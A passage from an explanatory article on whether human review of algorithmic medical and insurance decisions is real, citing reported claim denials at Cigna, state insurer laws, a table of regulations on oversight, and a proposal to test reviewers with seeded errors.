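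A clinician's signature is weak evidence of a proper review if the clinician spent only seconds on the case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for routine tests that patients had already received. If the figures are right, the doctors could not have read the patients' records. Their refusals might still have met the requirements of a law that says only that a clinician must make the decision.

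Arizona's requirement of independent judgement addresses this more directly, but to enforce it a regulator would have to find out how the medical director reached each decision. Review times would help, as would how often doctors reverse the denials that the software recommends, though a doctor who reversed denials at random would also appear independent.

These laws also don't cover many patients. State insurance rules generally don't apply to employers that pay for their workers' care directly, and federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, the programme in the nH Predict case. UnitedHealth says only its physicians may refuse care in that programme. This policy would satisfy a rule requiring a clinician's decision, but it would not show how much the software's prediction influenced the physician.

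### Which rules ask for proof?

| Rule | Status | What it requires of human oversight | Does it ask for evidence that oversight works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on CDS | In use, not binding | The clinician can review the basis for the advice | No, apart from usability testing in some cases |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From August 2028 for medical devices | Effective oversight by competent people who know about automation bias | Unclear, with no specified test |
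| FDA credibility framework | Draft | Testing of the human-AI team | Yes, for the team's overall performance |
| EMA-FDA principles | Voluntary | Assessment of the complete system | Yes, but with no method or pass mark |
| Annex 22 | Draft under revision | Monitoring of the operator where the company tests the model less | Yes, continuously |
| American malpractice law | In force | Care that meets the professional standard | Only after a patient has been harmed and sues |
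| State laws on insurers | In force in some states | A clinician decides on refusals | Mostly no |

Regulators could ask for evidence that reviewers catch errors, without dictating how a hospital or company organises its reviews. They could set a minimum share of seeded errors that reviewers must catch and a limit on how many correct outputs they may reject. To show with 95% confidence that its reviewers catch at least 70% of errors, an organisation would need them to catch about 50 out of 60 seeded errors.
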